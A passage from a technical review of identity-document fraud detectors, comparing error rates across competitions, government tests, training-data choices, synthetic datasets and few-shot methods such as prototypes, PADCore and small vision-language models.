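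### Printed cards with AI-generated contents

In June 2026, Das and colleagues tested nine detectors on genuine identity documents and a newer kind of fake. To make the fakes, they rebuilt document layouts from public reference images, used generative editing to add new faces and text, and printed 140 cards on plastic. They photographed each card with four devices under similar lighting, which gave 560 attack pictures. Another 136 pictures showed genuine documents, some with the same designs as the fakes. None of the detectors had been trained on any of these pictures. The table gives their error rates in percent.

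| Model | EER | Fakes accepted at 0.5 | Genuine rejected at 0.5 | BPCER100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.77 | 37.14 | 5.88 | 78.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.71 | 37.14 | 0.00 | 93.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.65 | 24.29 | 17.65 | 73.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.48 | 30.71 | 2.94 | 100.00 |
| DINOv2 | 29.41 | 27.14 | 38.24 | 97.06 |
| AS-DPAD | 32.32 | 27.86 | 32.35 | 79.41 |
| EdgeDoc | 47.06 | 30.71 | 76.47 | 97.79 |
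| Sunlight | 50.71 | 25.00 | 61.76 | 94.12 |
| Two-branch network | 52.14 | 32.14 | 82.35 | 100.00 |

Every model would have to reject more than 70% of genuine documents to stop 99% of the fakes. At the default threshold of 0.5, each model accepted between a quarter and just over a third of the fakes.

The four general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest EERs, although nobody had trained them for this task. One possible reason is that they can read the text and notice malformed letters. Das and colleagues found that generative editing reproduced English text correctly in 98% of fields, but Chinese in only 12% and Bengali in 6%. Malformed letters remain visible after printing, so a model that recognises them can detect a fake without fine traces of ink. Das and colleagues did not test whether the models relied on malformed letters.

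These four models are also the most out of date. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and DINOv3 has succeeded DINOv2. The newer models may not make the same errors.

Sunlight and EdgeDoc, the AG team's DeepID entry, did poorly partly because they had been trained for a different task, finding edits in image files. In this test, each fake was a print of a whole card, and printing and photographing it would have hidden many of the traces they detect. That does not explain why both rejected most genuine documents. They had learned what a genuine card looks like from *FantasyID*'s mock-ups, and official documents may have differed too much from those.

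Das and colleagues say that they counted pictures, but their published error rates appear to count one verdict per document, which would make the sample a quarter of the size. At a threshold of 0.5, every share of fakes accepted is a whole multiple of 1/140, and every share of genuine documents rejected is a whole multiple of 1/34, although there were 560 pictures of fakes and 136 of genuine documents.

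GPT-5 Mini, for example, rejected no genuine documents. Das and colleagues put the upper limit of its true rejection rate at 2.68%, treating the 136 pictures as independent. If the pictures showed only 34 documents, and a model tends to judge all pictures of one document alike, the limit would be about 10%. BPCER100 is even less certain, because it depends on only 1% of 560 pictures, or five or six, which could all show the same two cards.

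### Commercial products in US government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested complete commercial products with their thresholds already set. It did not publish the error rates from its first test of document checks, to avoid helping forgers. Vemury, an official who worked on the tests, called the rates "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

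More details are public about the second test, which was part of the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The department set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for three rates: fakes accepted, genuine documents rejected, and attempts the system failed to process. Five of the seven anonymous products missed the minimum standard for fakes accepted, and four missed it for genuine documents rejected, according to Biometric Update.

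Two companies have identified themselves. Microblink reports that its product was the only one to meet all three minimum standards, accepting 0.88% of fakes and rejecting 3.15% of genuine documents. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode's product rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes.

An EER always lies between the two error rates at any one threshold, so Microblink's must be between 0.88% and 3.15%, and Incode's between 0.6% and 13.79%. Incode's product might therefore be nearly as good as Microblink's at separating fakes from genuine documents, but with a threshold set to avoid rejecting genuine ones. We cannot tell from the published figures, which cover only one threshold for each product.

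Another product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes. Fakes were therefore over three times as likely as genuine documents to pass, so the threshold was not the main problem. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that nearly half of the products did no better than chance.

Microblink's EER is lower than any overall EER published for the ID-card competitions, although some detectors did about as well or better on Chilean cards alone. The tests also differ too much to compare directly. All the documents in the government test came from the United States, and some vendors may have plenty of US examples to train on. Microblink describes more than 2,000 test documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California and says the fakes were supplied through a Homeland Security laboratory.

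The Rally used ordinary consumer smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, which covers the selfie checks. The public figures for document checks give one pair of error rates per product, with no breakdown by phone, so they don't show whether Microblink's product works equally well on every camera or whether one phone accounts for most of its errors.

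## Does more varied training data help?

More varied data can help a detector, but pictures from a new source can also make it worse. The organisers of the 2024 ID-card competition trained three detectors. When they added 55,514 attack pictures from public collections to their private data, the equal error rate (EER) on official documents rose from 4.58% to 9.02%. The effect seems to depend on what the new pictures show and on whether a detector can tell which ones are fake from their source.

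### What a picture count leaves out

A collection can be large without being very varied. *IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 359,240 generated pictures of documents, but these show only 5,979 invented people and ten document designs, and only 500 imitate phone photographs. The table compares this collection with three others, including a private Chilean one that Tapia and colleagues list.

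| Collection | Pictures | People or cards | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDSPACE | 359,240 | 5,979 people | 10 |
| Private Chilean collection | 190,000 | 16,000 people | 1 |
| KID34K | 34,662 | 82 cards | 1 |
| Shared training set, 2025 competition | 12,000 | 155 cards | 24 |

Many photographs of one card can teach a network to ignore angle and lighting, but the network may still memorise the card. Adding cards from more people makes it harder for the network to rely on particular portraits and names, and adding card designs does the same for background patterns. Using more phones, printers and displays makes the traces of any one device less useful. This variety helps only if it occurs among both genuine cards and fakes. If new devices appear in only one of the two groups, the network may just learn to recognise those devices.

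Tapia and colleagues partly blame the poor 2024 results on public collections that repeat the same few cards. They say the most successful teams used private collections with many people and fewer pictures of each. This is weak evidence, because only five teams took part and their networks differed as well as their data. One team, Secure-ID, did no better than guessing after basing its training data on public mock-ups and making its attacks with one printer, two phones and two monitors.

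### The organisers' three detectors

The organisers' own three detectors allow a better comparison because they share a network design and the same 64,933 genuine pictures of official cards from Spain, Chile, Argentina and Costa Rica. The organisers trained one on 202,731 attack pictures they had made themselves, another on 55,514 attack pictures from the public collections MIDV-500 and MIDV-Holo, and the third on both sets. (According to the 2025 report, the third also used public genuine pictures, but the report's table still lists 64,933.) The table below gives the 2024 EERs in percent.

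| Test cards | Own attacks | Public attacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.70 | 3.10 | 3.98 |
| Guatemala | 2.50 | 7.90 | 13.69 |
| Panama | 7.20 | 12.98 | 11.78 |
| Mexico | 5.80 | 2.38 | 4.10 |
| All four | 4.58 | 7.17 | 9.02 |

The detector trained on the organisers' own attacks had an advantage, because the organisers made the test attacks the same way. It could have learned traces of their printers, displays and editing methods. A bank will see fakes made with other equipment, so the 7.17% for public attacks is probably a better guide to what it can expect. Even that figure may be too low, since the organisers also supplied the genuine pictures for both training and testing. Chile was the only test country in the training data, which may explain why the error on Chilean cards was so low.

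On Mexican cards the order reversed, and the detector trained on public attacks did best. To stop 99% of Mexican fakes, it would have to reject 5.7% of genuine cards, compared with 27.3% for the detector trained on the organisers' own attacks and 20.5% for the one trained on both. If each country supplied about 1,250 genuine pictures, the difference is too large to come only from the choice of test pictures. But each detector has only one result, and retraining could change it.

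Public collections cover many more designs than those of the organisers' four countries. MIDV-500 alone has 50 types of document. This variety might help with Mexican cards, whose layout varies a lot. But the organisers say the layout of Guatemalan cards also varies a lot, and the public data made results on those cards much worse.

In the 2025 test, the three detectors had EERs of 6.07%, 7.10% and 8.86%, so only the one trained on the organisers' own attacks got clearly worse. The other two had been trained on collections of mock-ups, which may have helped them detect the plastic mock-ups that the organisers apparently added that year. At the threshold that stops 99% of attacks, the detector trained on public attacks rejected 22.68% of genuine cards, slightly fewer than the 23.64% rejected by the one trained on the organisers' attacks.

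### Public data in a company's detector

The Chilean company IDVC entered two versions of its detector in 2024. According to Tapia and colleagues, the difference was that the second was also trained on public collections. The second version's EER was lower on Chilean cards (3.00%, compared with 4.90% for the first) but higher on cards from the other three countries. The largest increase was on Guatemalan cards, from 6.38% to 15.88%.

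Training with public data raised the error on Guatemalan and Panamanian cards for both IDVC and the organisers. On Chilean and Mexican cards, the effects went in opposite directions. Which version performs better also depends on the threshold. On Panamanian cards, IDVC's second version had a higher EER than its first, but when the threshold was set to stop 99% of attacks, it rejected fewer genuine cards (69.0%, compared with 86.2%).

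IDVC's private data were probably mostly Chilean, so its training images of most foreign designs may have been only public mock-ups. Labelling these as attacks could have taught the network to reject foreign designs, while labelling them as genuine could have taught it to accept printed cards. Either could raise the error on foreign cards with little effect on Chilean cards.

### How a network can learn the source

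Mixing collections causes trouble when one contains a much larger share of genuine pictures than another. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, trained the same CLIP model for both tracks of the 2025 competition. For Track 1 it used only the shared training set. For Track 2 it added its own pictures, mostly of official documents from Switzerland and neighbouring countries. Tapia and colleagues give these approximate numbers:

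| Source | Genuine | Attacks | Genuine pictures per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training set | 3,000 | 9,000 | 0.33 |
| Idiap's own pictures | 48,000 | 6,000 | 8 |

A network that labelled every picture from Idiap's collection genuine and every shared picture an attack would be right about 57,000 of 66,000 pictures, or 86%, without learning anything about forgery. The odds that a picture is genuine are 24 times higher in Idiap's collection than in the shared set (8 / 0.33), so training rewards the network for telling the two collections apart.

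This clue is useless in a test where genuine cards and fakes come from the same new source, and it can even make detection worse. Fakes copied from official documents may look more like Idiap's collection than like the shared mock-ups, which would make the network more likely to accept them.

Idiap's EER rose from 14.12% in Track 1 to 31.94% in Track 2. If the two tests differed only in whether 3,000 plastic mock-ups counted as genuine or as attacks, that difference cannot explain the whole increase.

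At its EER in Track 1, Idiap's model rejected about 1,130 of 8,000 genuine pictures and accepted 2,238 of 15,851 attacks. In the worst case for Track 2, all the rejected pictures showed official cards and all 3,000 mock-ups passed. With the Track 2 labels, the error rates at the same threshold would then be

BPCER = 1,130 / 5,000 = 22.6%

APCER = (2,238 + 3,000) / 18,851 = 27.8%

The EER must lie between these two rates, so the Track 1 model's EER in Track 2 was at most 27.8%. The model with more training data had an EER at least four percentage points higher than that. The source of the data may explain this. Another possible reason is that Idiap's own pictures included no composites, so the extra data made composites a smaller share of the training set.

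A simple precaution is to keep the proportion of genuine pictures the same in every training source. This is impossible if a source contains only attacks, which was true of the public data used to train two of the organisers' detectors.

The detector trained only on public attacks could have separated its training classes perfectly by source, because all its genuine pictures were private and all its attacks were public. It still had an EER of 7.17% on a test where both classes came from the organisers, so it must have learned real traces of forgery. For the detector trained on both sets of attacks, source was a weaker clue to the class, yet its EER was higher, at 9.02%. Learning the source may have contributed to that error rate but can't fully explain it.

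### What the 2025 entrants trained on

The next table compares training data and EERs in Track 2.

| Detector | Training pictures | Genuine cards in training | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, own attacks | 267,664 | Official, four countries | 6.07% |
| Incode | About 218,000 | Mostly official | 6.36% |
| Organisers, public attacks | 120,447 | Official, four countries | 7.10% |
| IDVC | About 140,000 | Mostly Chilean | 23.87% |
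| Idiap | About 66,000 | Official European documents and shared mock-ups | 31.94% |
| InvestigAI | 136,032 | Public mock-ups and computer-generated cards | 34.64% |

The number of training pictures is a poor predictor of a detector's performance. InvestigAI trained on more pictures than the organisers' detector that used public attacks, but its EER was almost five times as high. IDVC trained on about as many pictures as InvestigAI, but only about 250 came from each of three countries other than Chile.

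InvestigAI took its 32,419 pictures labelled genuine and its 103,613 attacks from the same public collections: MIDV-Holo, DLC-2021 and IDNet. Its network therefore learned to accept mock-ups, which count as fakes in Track 2. By contrast, about 130,000 of Incode's pictures showed authentic documents, and some of its attacks were artificial.

The two entrants also used different networks, so their results alone don't show how much of the gap came from the data. Incode combined three specialised classifiers, while InvestigAI used a single EfficientNetV2-S, a fairly small standard network.

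The organisers' baseline for Track 1 is a useful comparison because it used EfficientNetV2-S, as InvestigAI did. It was trained on only 9,606 pictures from the shared set and had an EER of 16.51%. By the same worst-case calculation as for Idiap, its EER with the Track 2 labels would be at most 29.8%, still below InvestigAI's 34.64%. InvestigAI had 14 times as many pictures, so too few pictures was not its main problem. However, the organisers made both the shared training set and the test, and may have used some of the same equipment for both.

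### Do genuine pictures matter more than attacks?

Tapia and Busch write that the key to generalisation is "to have representative bona fide images instead of thousands of attacks". They base this partly on a comparison of official Chilean cards with IDNet's computer-generated ones. All 14 pretrained networks they used as feature extractors had a lower EER on the Chilean cards, with a best result of 6.33%, compared with 27.86% on IDNet. The Chilean training set was also smaller, with 3,510 genuine pictures and 21,092 attacks to IDNet's 10,000 and 40,000.

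This only weakly supports the claim. The attacks differed as well as the genuine cards, changing from prints, screens and composites to digital edits. Tapia and Busch also tested each detector on the collection it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't measure how well detectors work on new data. When they trained whole networks, the order reversed, with EERs below 1% on IDNet but 5.45% at best on Chilean cards.

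The competition gives better evidence for their view. InvestigAI and one of the organisers' detectors were both trained on attack pictures from public collections, but only the organisers had official genuine cards. On the same test, InvestigAI had an EER of 34.64% and the organisers' detector had 7.10%. The networks and the exact public collections differed, and the organisers' genuine training pictures may have resembled those in the test. Still, the gap is more than 27 points, even though InvestigAI had almost twice as many attack pictures.

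The choice of training attacks also matters, so "instead of" is too strong. The organisers' detectors all had the same genuine pictures, but in 2024 the choice of attacks still changed the EER from 4.58% to 9.02%, and from 2.50% to 13.69% on Guatemalan cards. A direct test of the claim would keep the attacks and the network fixed and change only the genuine pictures, first from mock-ups to official cards and then from a few people to many.

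### Early experiments with artificial pictures

Because official cards are hard to obtain, several teams have tried to generate training data. In *Synthetic ID Card Image Generation for Improving Presentation Attack Detection*, Benalcazar, Tapia and colleagues (2022) tested whether synthetic images could replace half of a private Chilean training set. They kept one half and compared different ways of supplying the other. They trained one detector to detect prints and screens, and another to detect composites. The table gives EERs in percent.

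| Added to the first half | Screens | Composites |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the captured pictures | 1.82 | 2.33 |
| Genuine pictures turned into attacks by a neural network (CycleGAN) | 2.93 | – |
| Card templates filled with invented data | 2.93 | 6.03 |
| Cards generated from scratch (StyleGAN2) | 3.77 | 6.75 |
| Genuine pictures with print or screen texture added | 6.50 | – |
| All available artificial sources | 6.18 | 6.30 |

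Captured pictures were the best training data for both types of attack. For prints, CycleGAN's pictures worked about as well, with an EER of around 1.5%. Artificial composites were a poor substitute. Combining all the sources gave the print-and-screen detector 43,673 training pictures instead of 17,048, but more than tripled its EER on screens compared with captured pictures alone.

The cards that StyleGAN2 generated from scratch had illegible text, and different cards had almost the same name. For the texture method, Benalcazar and colleagues started with photographs of plain coloured sheets and displays, subtracted the known colour and added the remaining print or screen pattern to pictures of genuine cards.

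They did not train a detector on the first half alone, so their results show how artificial pictures compare with captured ones, but not whether adding artificial pictures is better than adding nothing.

*Open-Set* (Markham, Espín and colleagues, 2023) compared captured and artificial attacks as additional training data, using public mock-ups. For prints, the EER was 4.28% with half of the data and 3.79% with all of it. Replacing the second half of the attacks with artificial ones gave an EER between 3.16% and 4.31%, depending on the generator. For screens, the EER was 0.29 percentage points higher with artificial attacks than with captured ones.

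The best generator, pix2pixHD, seems to have beaten captured attacks on prints, but the difference of 0.63 points is only about 21 of the 3,386 prints in the test. Those prints are video frames of just ten documents, or about 339 frames per document. If errors on frames of the same document have a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed value), the number of independent pictures that would be equally informative is

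3,386 / (1 + 338 × 0.3) = 33

With so few, 3.16% and 3.79% are practically the same result.

The sources were also unbalanced. Genuine pictures came from MIDV-2020 and DLC-2021, while all the captured attacks came from DLC-2021. A network that recognised MIDV-2020 pictures could correctly label them genuine from their source alone. The test had the same imbalance, so this shortcut would lower the measured error.

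### SynID and IDSPACE

Newer datasets look more realistic, but there is still little evidence that they improve detection of fake official documents. In *SynID*, Tapia, Stockhardt and colleagues (2025) generated images of 3,000 Spanish, Portuguese and Polish passports with invented holders. They then photographed each passport as a printout and on a laptop screen, bringing the total to 9,000 images.

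Detectors trained and tested on Spanish, Portuguese and Polish passports had equal error rates (EERs) between 0.70% and 11.0%. Detectors trained only on the Spanish and Portuguese passports had EERs on the Polish ones of 0.81% to 11.36% for prints and 0% to 2.31% for screens. Leaving Polish passports out of training seems to have done little harm to accuracy.

This may be because the "genuine" passports appear to be the generated image files themselves, while all the attacks are photographs. A network could do well by recognising whether a camera took the picture, and that clue would work just as well for Poland. It would not help a bank, which receives photographs of genuine documents too. Printing the passports on suitable material and using photographs of them as the genuine class would remove the clue, although the printed passports would still be mock-ups.

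Detectors trained on other data did much worse on SynID, with an EER of over 17% for one trained on Chilean cards and over 20% for one trained on IDNet's passports. This shows that SynID differs from those collections, but not that training on it would help with official passports. Companies need written permission to use SynID commercially, according to the dataset's download page, da/sec's *Syn-Pass*.

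IDSPACE tries to make generated documents resemble a particular collection by adjusting settings such as font, text colour and image quality. For each combination of settings, the program copies a few example documents and calculates

score = visual similarity + average agreement

Agreement is the share of documents for which an existing detector gives the same verdict on the original and the copy. The program uses earlier scores to choose which settings to try next. With 40 examples, agreement for one detector was 95% on new documents, compared with 54% when the program used only visual similarity. With two examples, agreement was 81%.

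Xie and colleagues then trained four networks on IDSPACE or on their older dataset, IDNet. They tested the networks on MIDV mock-ups and on edited versions with a field taken from another card. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Trained on IDNet | Trained on IDSPACE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91.56 | 98.66 |
| Inception-v3 | 95.36 | 99.58 |
| DenseNet | 87.34 | 95.36 |
| EfficientNet | 98.73 | 99.58 |

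Every network did better with IDSPACE, but Xie and colleagues had tuned the generator with 40 documents from the test collection and a detector trained on half of that collection, so the test data was not really new. The result suggests that a few examples can help adapt artificial data to a known target, which could be useful to a bank about to accept a new type of card. The test used digital mock-ups with digital edits, so it did not cover official documents, physical fakes or phone cameras.

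## Which methods reduce the loss?

Xie and colleagues needed only 40 documents from a new collection to adapt their generated training data to it. Other methods use a few new examples in the detector itself, or start from a foundation model to avoid needing any. Several have low error rates in their own tests, but what was left out of training differed from test to test.

| Method | Needed from the new setting | What was new in the test |
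|---|---|---|
| Foundation model with a small classifier | Nothing, unless the threshold has to move | An attack type |
| PADCore | Nothing at first, labelled fakes to add an attack | An attack type, or fakes from another database |
| Prototypes | Labelled genuine cards and fakes | A country |
| Small vision-language model | Labelled genuine cards and fakes | Artificial passports |
| Clustering | Many unlabelled pictures and people to review them | A country and a kind of fraud |

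None of these tests changed only the phone. The closest evidence about new equipment is still the student-card experiment in which Chen and colleagues compared each document with a reference.

### Foundation models with a small classifier

A foundation model has already learned from millions of general images, so a very small classifier on top of its embeddings may be enough to separate genuine cards from fakes. Tapia and Busch tested two such classifiers. They call the one with a single output neuron "zero-shot", although the neuron is trained on labelled cards, and the one with an extra layer "fine-tuning". The extra layer changed the equal error rate (EER) by less than four percentage points in 41 of 42 leave-one-out comparisons on Chilean cards.

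The choice of pretrained network mattered more. The next table gives EERs on Chilean cards when training included every attack type and each network had the extra layer.

| Pretrained networks | EER |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, three sizes | 6.33% to 7.72% |
| CLIP, three versions | 9.51% to 14.01% |
| Swin, three versions | 15.11% to 16.56% |
| Five convolutional networks | 15.65% to 23.14% |

Training a whole network worked slightly better than any of these. The small version of Swin, a general image network, had an EER of 16.56% with the extra layer and 5.45% after full training. Both versions used the same 24,602 training pictures, so using DINOv2 without retraining it saved computing time but did not reduce data collection.

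Fixed features might still be safer on unfamiliar data, since they can't adapt to the quirks of one phone or printer. Tapia and Busch did not test this, because they left attacks out of training only for the networks with small classifiers. Repeating those tests with the fully trained Swin would show whether it loses its advantage on an attack it has not seen.

### Averaging two detectors

Tapia and Busch also averaged the scores of DINOv2 and DenseNet121, a convolutional network, on IDNet's computer-generated cards. Averaging can help when two detectors make different mistakes. If DINOv2 gives a fake a score of 0.4 and DenseNet121 gives it 0.9, the average is 0.65, which is high enough for a system with a threshold of 0.5 to catch the fake.

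The EER was 27.86% for DINOv2 alone and 8.25% for DINOv2 combined with DenseNet121. Das and colleagues attribute the drop to the two networks' complementary strengths, but their fusion results list the EER for DenseNet121 alone as 15.65%, apparently by mistake. That is its EER on Chilean cards, and the BPCER10 and BPCER20 listed beside it are also for Chilean cards. On IDNet, DenseNet121 had an EER of 37.24% with a small classifier and less than 1% after full training.

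Tapia and Busch probably used the fully trained DenseNet121 in the average, as their description of the method also suggests. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the two detectors err independently, averaging detectors with EERs of 27.86% and 37.24% would give an EER of roughly 26%, far above 8.25%. If they did use the fully trained version, DenseNet121 would have done better alone.

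Both networks had trained on IDNet, whichever version they used, so the result does not measure how well averaging works on a new country, phone or attack.

### How PADCore classifies squares

PADCore, the detector by Pahor and colleagues, cuts a card into squares as FakeIDet2 does, but trains no neural network of its own:

1. DINOv2 or DINOv3, with its weights fixed, turns each square into a list of numbers. PADCore takes them from three of the network's twelve layers.
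2. For each of the four classes (genuine, print, screen and composite), a program sorts the training squares into as many as 10,000 groups and stores the average of each group.
3. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical statistical method, learns from these averages how to separate the classes.
4. LDA estimates class probabilities for every square of a new card, and PADCore averages them.

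The stored averages are therefore a condensed training set. PADCore does not search for the one most like a new square. Instead, LDA compares the square with the centre of each class and gives less weight to features that vary a lot within classes. For unrelated features, the squared distance to a class is

distance² = sum of (difference from class average / standard deviation)²

Suppose one feature measures brightness, with a standard deviation of 3, and another measures ink dots, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Genuine squares average (0, 0) and prints average (3, 1). A new square at (2.5, 0.1) is bright but has almost no dots. Its ordinary squared distance is 1.06 to the prints and 6.26 to the genuine squares, so it looks like a print. The LDA formula gives distances of 3.27 to the prints and 0.73 to the genuine squares, correctly treating brightness as unimportant.

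Using layers 5, 8 and 11 of DINOv3 instead of only the last layer reduced the overall EER from 8.6% to 1.9% on 64-pixel squares from partly blacked-out cards. Middle layers worked best on composites, and later layers worked best on screens. Pahor and colleagues seem to have compared the layers on the same cards they used for the final test, so 1.9% may be too low.

PADCore took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to train in its slowest configuration, while FakeIDet2 took between 85 minutes and almost eight hours on an older graphics card. Nearly all of PADCore's training time is spent computing features, which the bank can store. After collecting labelled examples of a new attack, the bank could compute their features and refit the classifier in about ten seconds.

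### PADCore on missing attacks

Pahor and colleagues repeated the leave-one-out test for attacks 100 times, with different random starting points for the grouping. The table gives the percentage EER on the left-out attack, with FakeIDet2's single result for comparison.

| Missing attack | FakeIDet2 | PADCore, average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 36.00 | 17.9 |
| Print | 6.77 | 33.8 |
| Composite | 50.96 | 49.8 |

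PADCore halved the error on unseen screens but made it five times as high on unseen prints. Pahor and colleagues think that squares from prints look more like genuine squares than like squares from screens or composites, so LDA classifies them as genuine. PADCore trained on the same kind of composites as FakeIDet2 and still missed a third of the prints, which casts some doubt on the explanation that FakeIDet2 recognised prints because composites contain pieces of them.

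With all attacks in training, PADCore had an EER of 5.1% on composites, compared with 16.29% for FakeIDet2. But PADCore probably had the easier test. FakeIDet2's test cards were fully visible, while Pahor and colleagues tested PADCore on the published squares, which come from blacked-out cards. The published composites also seem to include only squares with altered content, about 25 per photograph. If so, PADCore averaged its scores over only those squares, whereas a bank would have to find them among hundreds of genuine ones.

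If only altered squares counted, PADCore must have failed on unseen composites because it classified the altered squares themselves as genuine, not because genuine squares outvoted them. FakeIDet2 may have failed for the same reason, and not only because of how it combines squares.

The 100 runs also help show whether detectors improve on the remaining attacks when one is left out of training. PADCore's EER on composites fell from 5.1% to 3.7% without screens and to 4.0% without prints. On screens it fell from 2.2% to 0.9% without composites and hardly changed without prints. Each of these gains amounts to about one test image and is far smaller than FakeIDet2's fall from 16.29% to 7.17%. However, the runs varied only the grouping of squares, so they do not show how much FakeIDet2's results would vary if it were retrained.

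### PADCore on other databases

PADCore and FakeIDet2 rank in opposite orders on DLC-2021 and KID34K. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) in percent. FakeIDet2's figures are averages over resampled test sets, so they differ slightly from its original results.

| Fakes | FakeIDet2 | PADCore |
|---|---|---|
| DLC-2021, screens | 4.57 | 27.61 |
| DLC-2021, greyscale prints | 10.59 | 21.86 |
| DLC-2021, all | 9.56 | 18.08 |
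| KID34K, screens | 14.44 | 4.14 |
| KID34K, all | 14.47 | 4.73 |

Pahor and colleagues attribute the poor result on DLC-2021's screens to their lower quality, which produces different traces from those of the laptop display in the training data. But KID34K also contains many unfamiliar displays, and PADCore detected those attacks well. Video compression is another possible cause, because DLC-2021's pictures are video frames, unlike KID34K's.

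PADCore's 4.73% on KID34K could partly reflect differences unrelated to forgery, because the genuine cards and the fakes came from different databases, as in the original FakeIDet2 test.

With 2,000 stored averages per class, PADCore's EER on DLC-2021 varied widely from run to run. With 10,000, it was more stable, but the average error on PADCore's own database was higher, at 3.8%. A bank that refits the detector often would need to test each new version, since an unlucky grouping could make the detector much worse on unfamiliar pictures.

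### Prototypes from a few examples

A prototypical network also compares new pictures with class averages, but it learns the embedding for this purpose. It starts with a "support set" of labelled examples. If *f*(*x*) is the embedding of picture *x*, the prototype of a class with *K* examples is

*c* = [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₖ)] / *K*

The detector assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest prototype. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Three genuine cards at (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) average to the prototype (1, 1), and three screen attacks at (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3) average to the prototype (3, 2). A new picture at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from the genuine prototype and 2 from the attack prototype, so the detector accepts it as genuine.

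The usual training method turns these distances into probabilities:

P(attack) = e^(−distance² to attack) / [e^(−distance² to attack) + e^(−distance² to genuine)]

In the example, this is e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−1)) = 27%. If the picture is an attack, the loss is −log(0.27) = 1.3, and training changes the embedding to move similar attacks closer to their prototype. Each training round, or "episode", uses a new support set and new pictures to classify. This trains the network to classify pictures from a handful of examples, as it will have to do later.

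In *Few-Shot Learning*, Rocamora, Espín and Tapia (2024) used this method to extend a detector from Spanish and Chilean cards to Argentine and Costa Rican ones. They printed invented identities on plastic cards to stand in for genuine documents, then made the attacks by showing pictures of those cards on various displays and photographing them. The collection has 144 identities and about 56,000 pictures. They report competitive performance with five identities and fewer than 100 pictures from each new country.

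This was a fairly mild change, because the same team made the cards for all four countries and screen attacks were the only fakes. A display's pixel grid looks much the same whichever country's card it shows, so a detector that recognised the grid would need little information about the new card design.

Pictures of only five identities also contain less information than their number suggests. If embeddings of the same card have a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed value), 100 pictures, 20 of each of five cards, are as informative as about 15 independent pictures, and more pictures of those cards could not raise this above 17. One picture each of 50 different cards would be as informative as 50 independent pictures.

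### Official cards from Central America

A second study by the same three researchers, *From Simulation to Production* (2026), used official cards. According to Facephi, which employs two of them, the team used 50 samples to extend a detector trained on Chilean data to Nicaragua, Honduras and El Salvador. Das and colleagues describe the samples as 50 identities from a new country, and report an average EER of 3.10% and a BPCER20 of 2.80%. The detector did nearly as well as detectors trained conventionally on much more data.

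This is stronger evidence than the 2024 study because the genuine cards were official and the attacks included colour prints as well as screens. Prints were easier to detect, which Das and colleagues attribute to distinctive traces of ink and paper. The attacks did not include composites, on which FakeIDet2 did worst.

Neither Facephi nor Das and colleagues report the Chilean detector's error in the new countries without the 50 identities, so it is unclear how much those identities helped. If the error was already 5%, they helped only a little, but if it was 30%, they were essential. Comparing the results with those of an ordinary detector retrained on the same 50 identities would show whether prototypes make better use of scarce data.

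Fifty identities may be few for a company with customers in the country, but a newcomer would still need permission to use official documents. It would also need fake cards, because the detector needs a prototype for attacks as well as for genuine cards.

### Why a new country does not stand in for a new phone

The two-number example shows why a detector that adapts to a new country may still fail on a new phone or attack. If a new country's design adds 1.5 to the first number of every embedding, prototypes computed from that country's cards move by the same amount, from (1, 1) and (3, 2) to (2.5, 1) and (4.5, 2).

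| Picture | Prototypes | Squared distance to genuine | Squared distance to attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine card from the new country, at (2.5, 1) | Old | 2.25 | 1.25 | Attack |
| The same card | New | 0 | 5 | Genuine |
| Genuine card from the new country on a new phone, at (4, 1) | New | 2.25 | 1.25 | Attack |
| Unfamiliar composite from the new country, at (3, 1) | New | 0.25 | 3.25 | Genuine |

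The new prototypes correct the mistake on the new country's cards. If a new phone then shifts the embeddings by another 1.5, the detector again rejects a genuine card, because the examples came from older phones. It accepts the composite because an altered card can resemble a genuine one more than it resembles the screens and prints used to build the attack prototype.

A bank could add examples from each new phone to the support set, but it would need fakes photographed with that phone too. Alternatively, training episodes could take the support set from one phone and the pictures to classify from another, which would reward embeddings that stay the same across phones. To test this, researchers could leave one phone out of every episode and report the error on that phone separately. FakeIDet2-db has only three phones, so researchers would need a larger collection to show that the method works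 on phones in general.

### Small vision-language models

Vision-language models process text as well as images, so they might detect errors in a card's wording or layout. In *From Vision to Text*, Zeng, Tapia and colleagues (2026) adapted the 500-million- and 2.2-billion-parameter versions of SmolVLM2, a compact open model. They built one detector that generates its decision as text and another that classifies the card directly.

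For the first detector, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is a layer's table of weights, the adapted layer uses

*W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, *B* might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* the reverse. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This reduces the cost of training, but does not remove the need for labelled cards.

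Without training on cards, the multimodal models that Zeng and colleagues tested had EERs above 45%, close to guessing. After training on official cards, the text-generating detector had EERs of 0.93% on Chilean cards and 5.99% on Mexican ones. The summary by Das and colleagues indicates that the training data included cards from both countries. If so, neither figure measures the error on a country missing from training, although Das and colleagues describe them as cross-country results.

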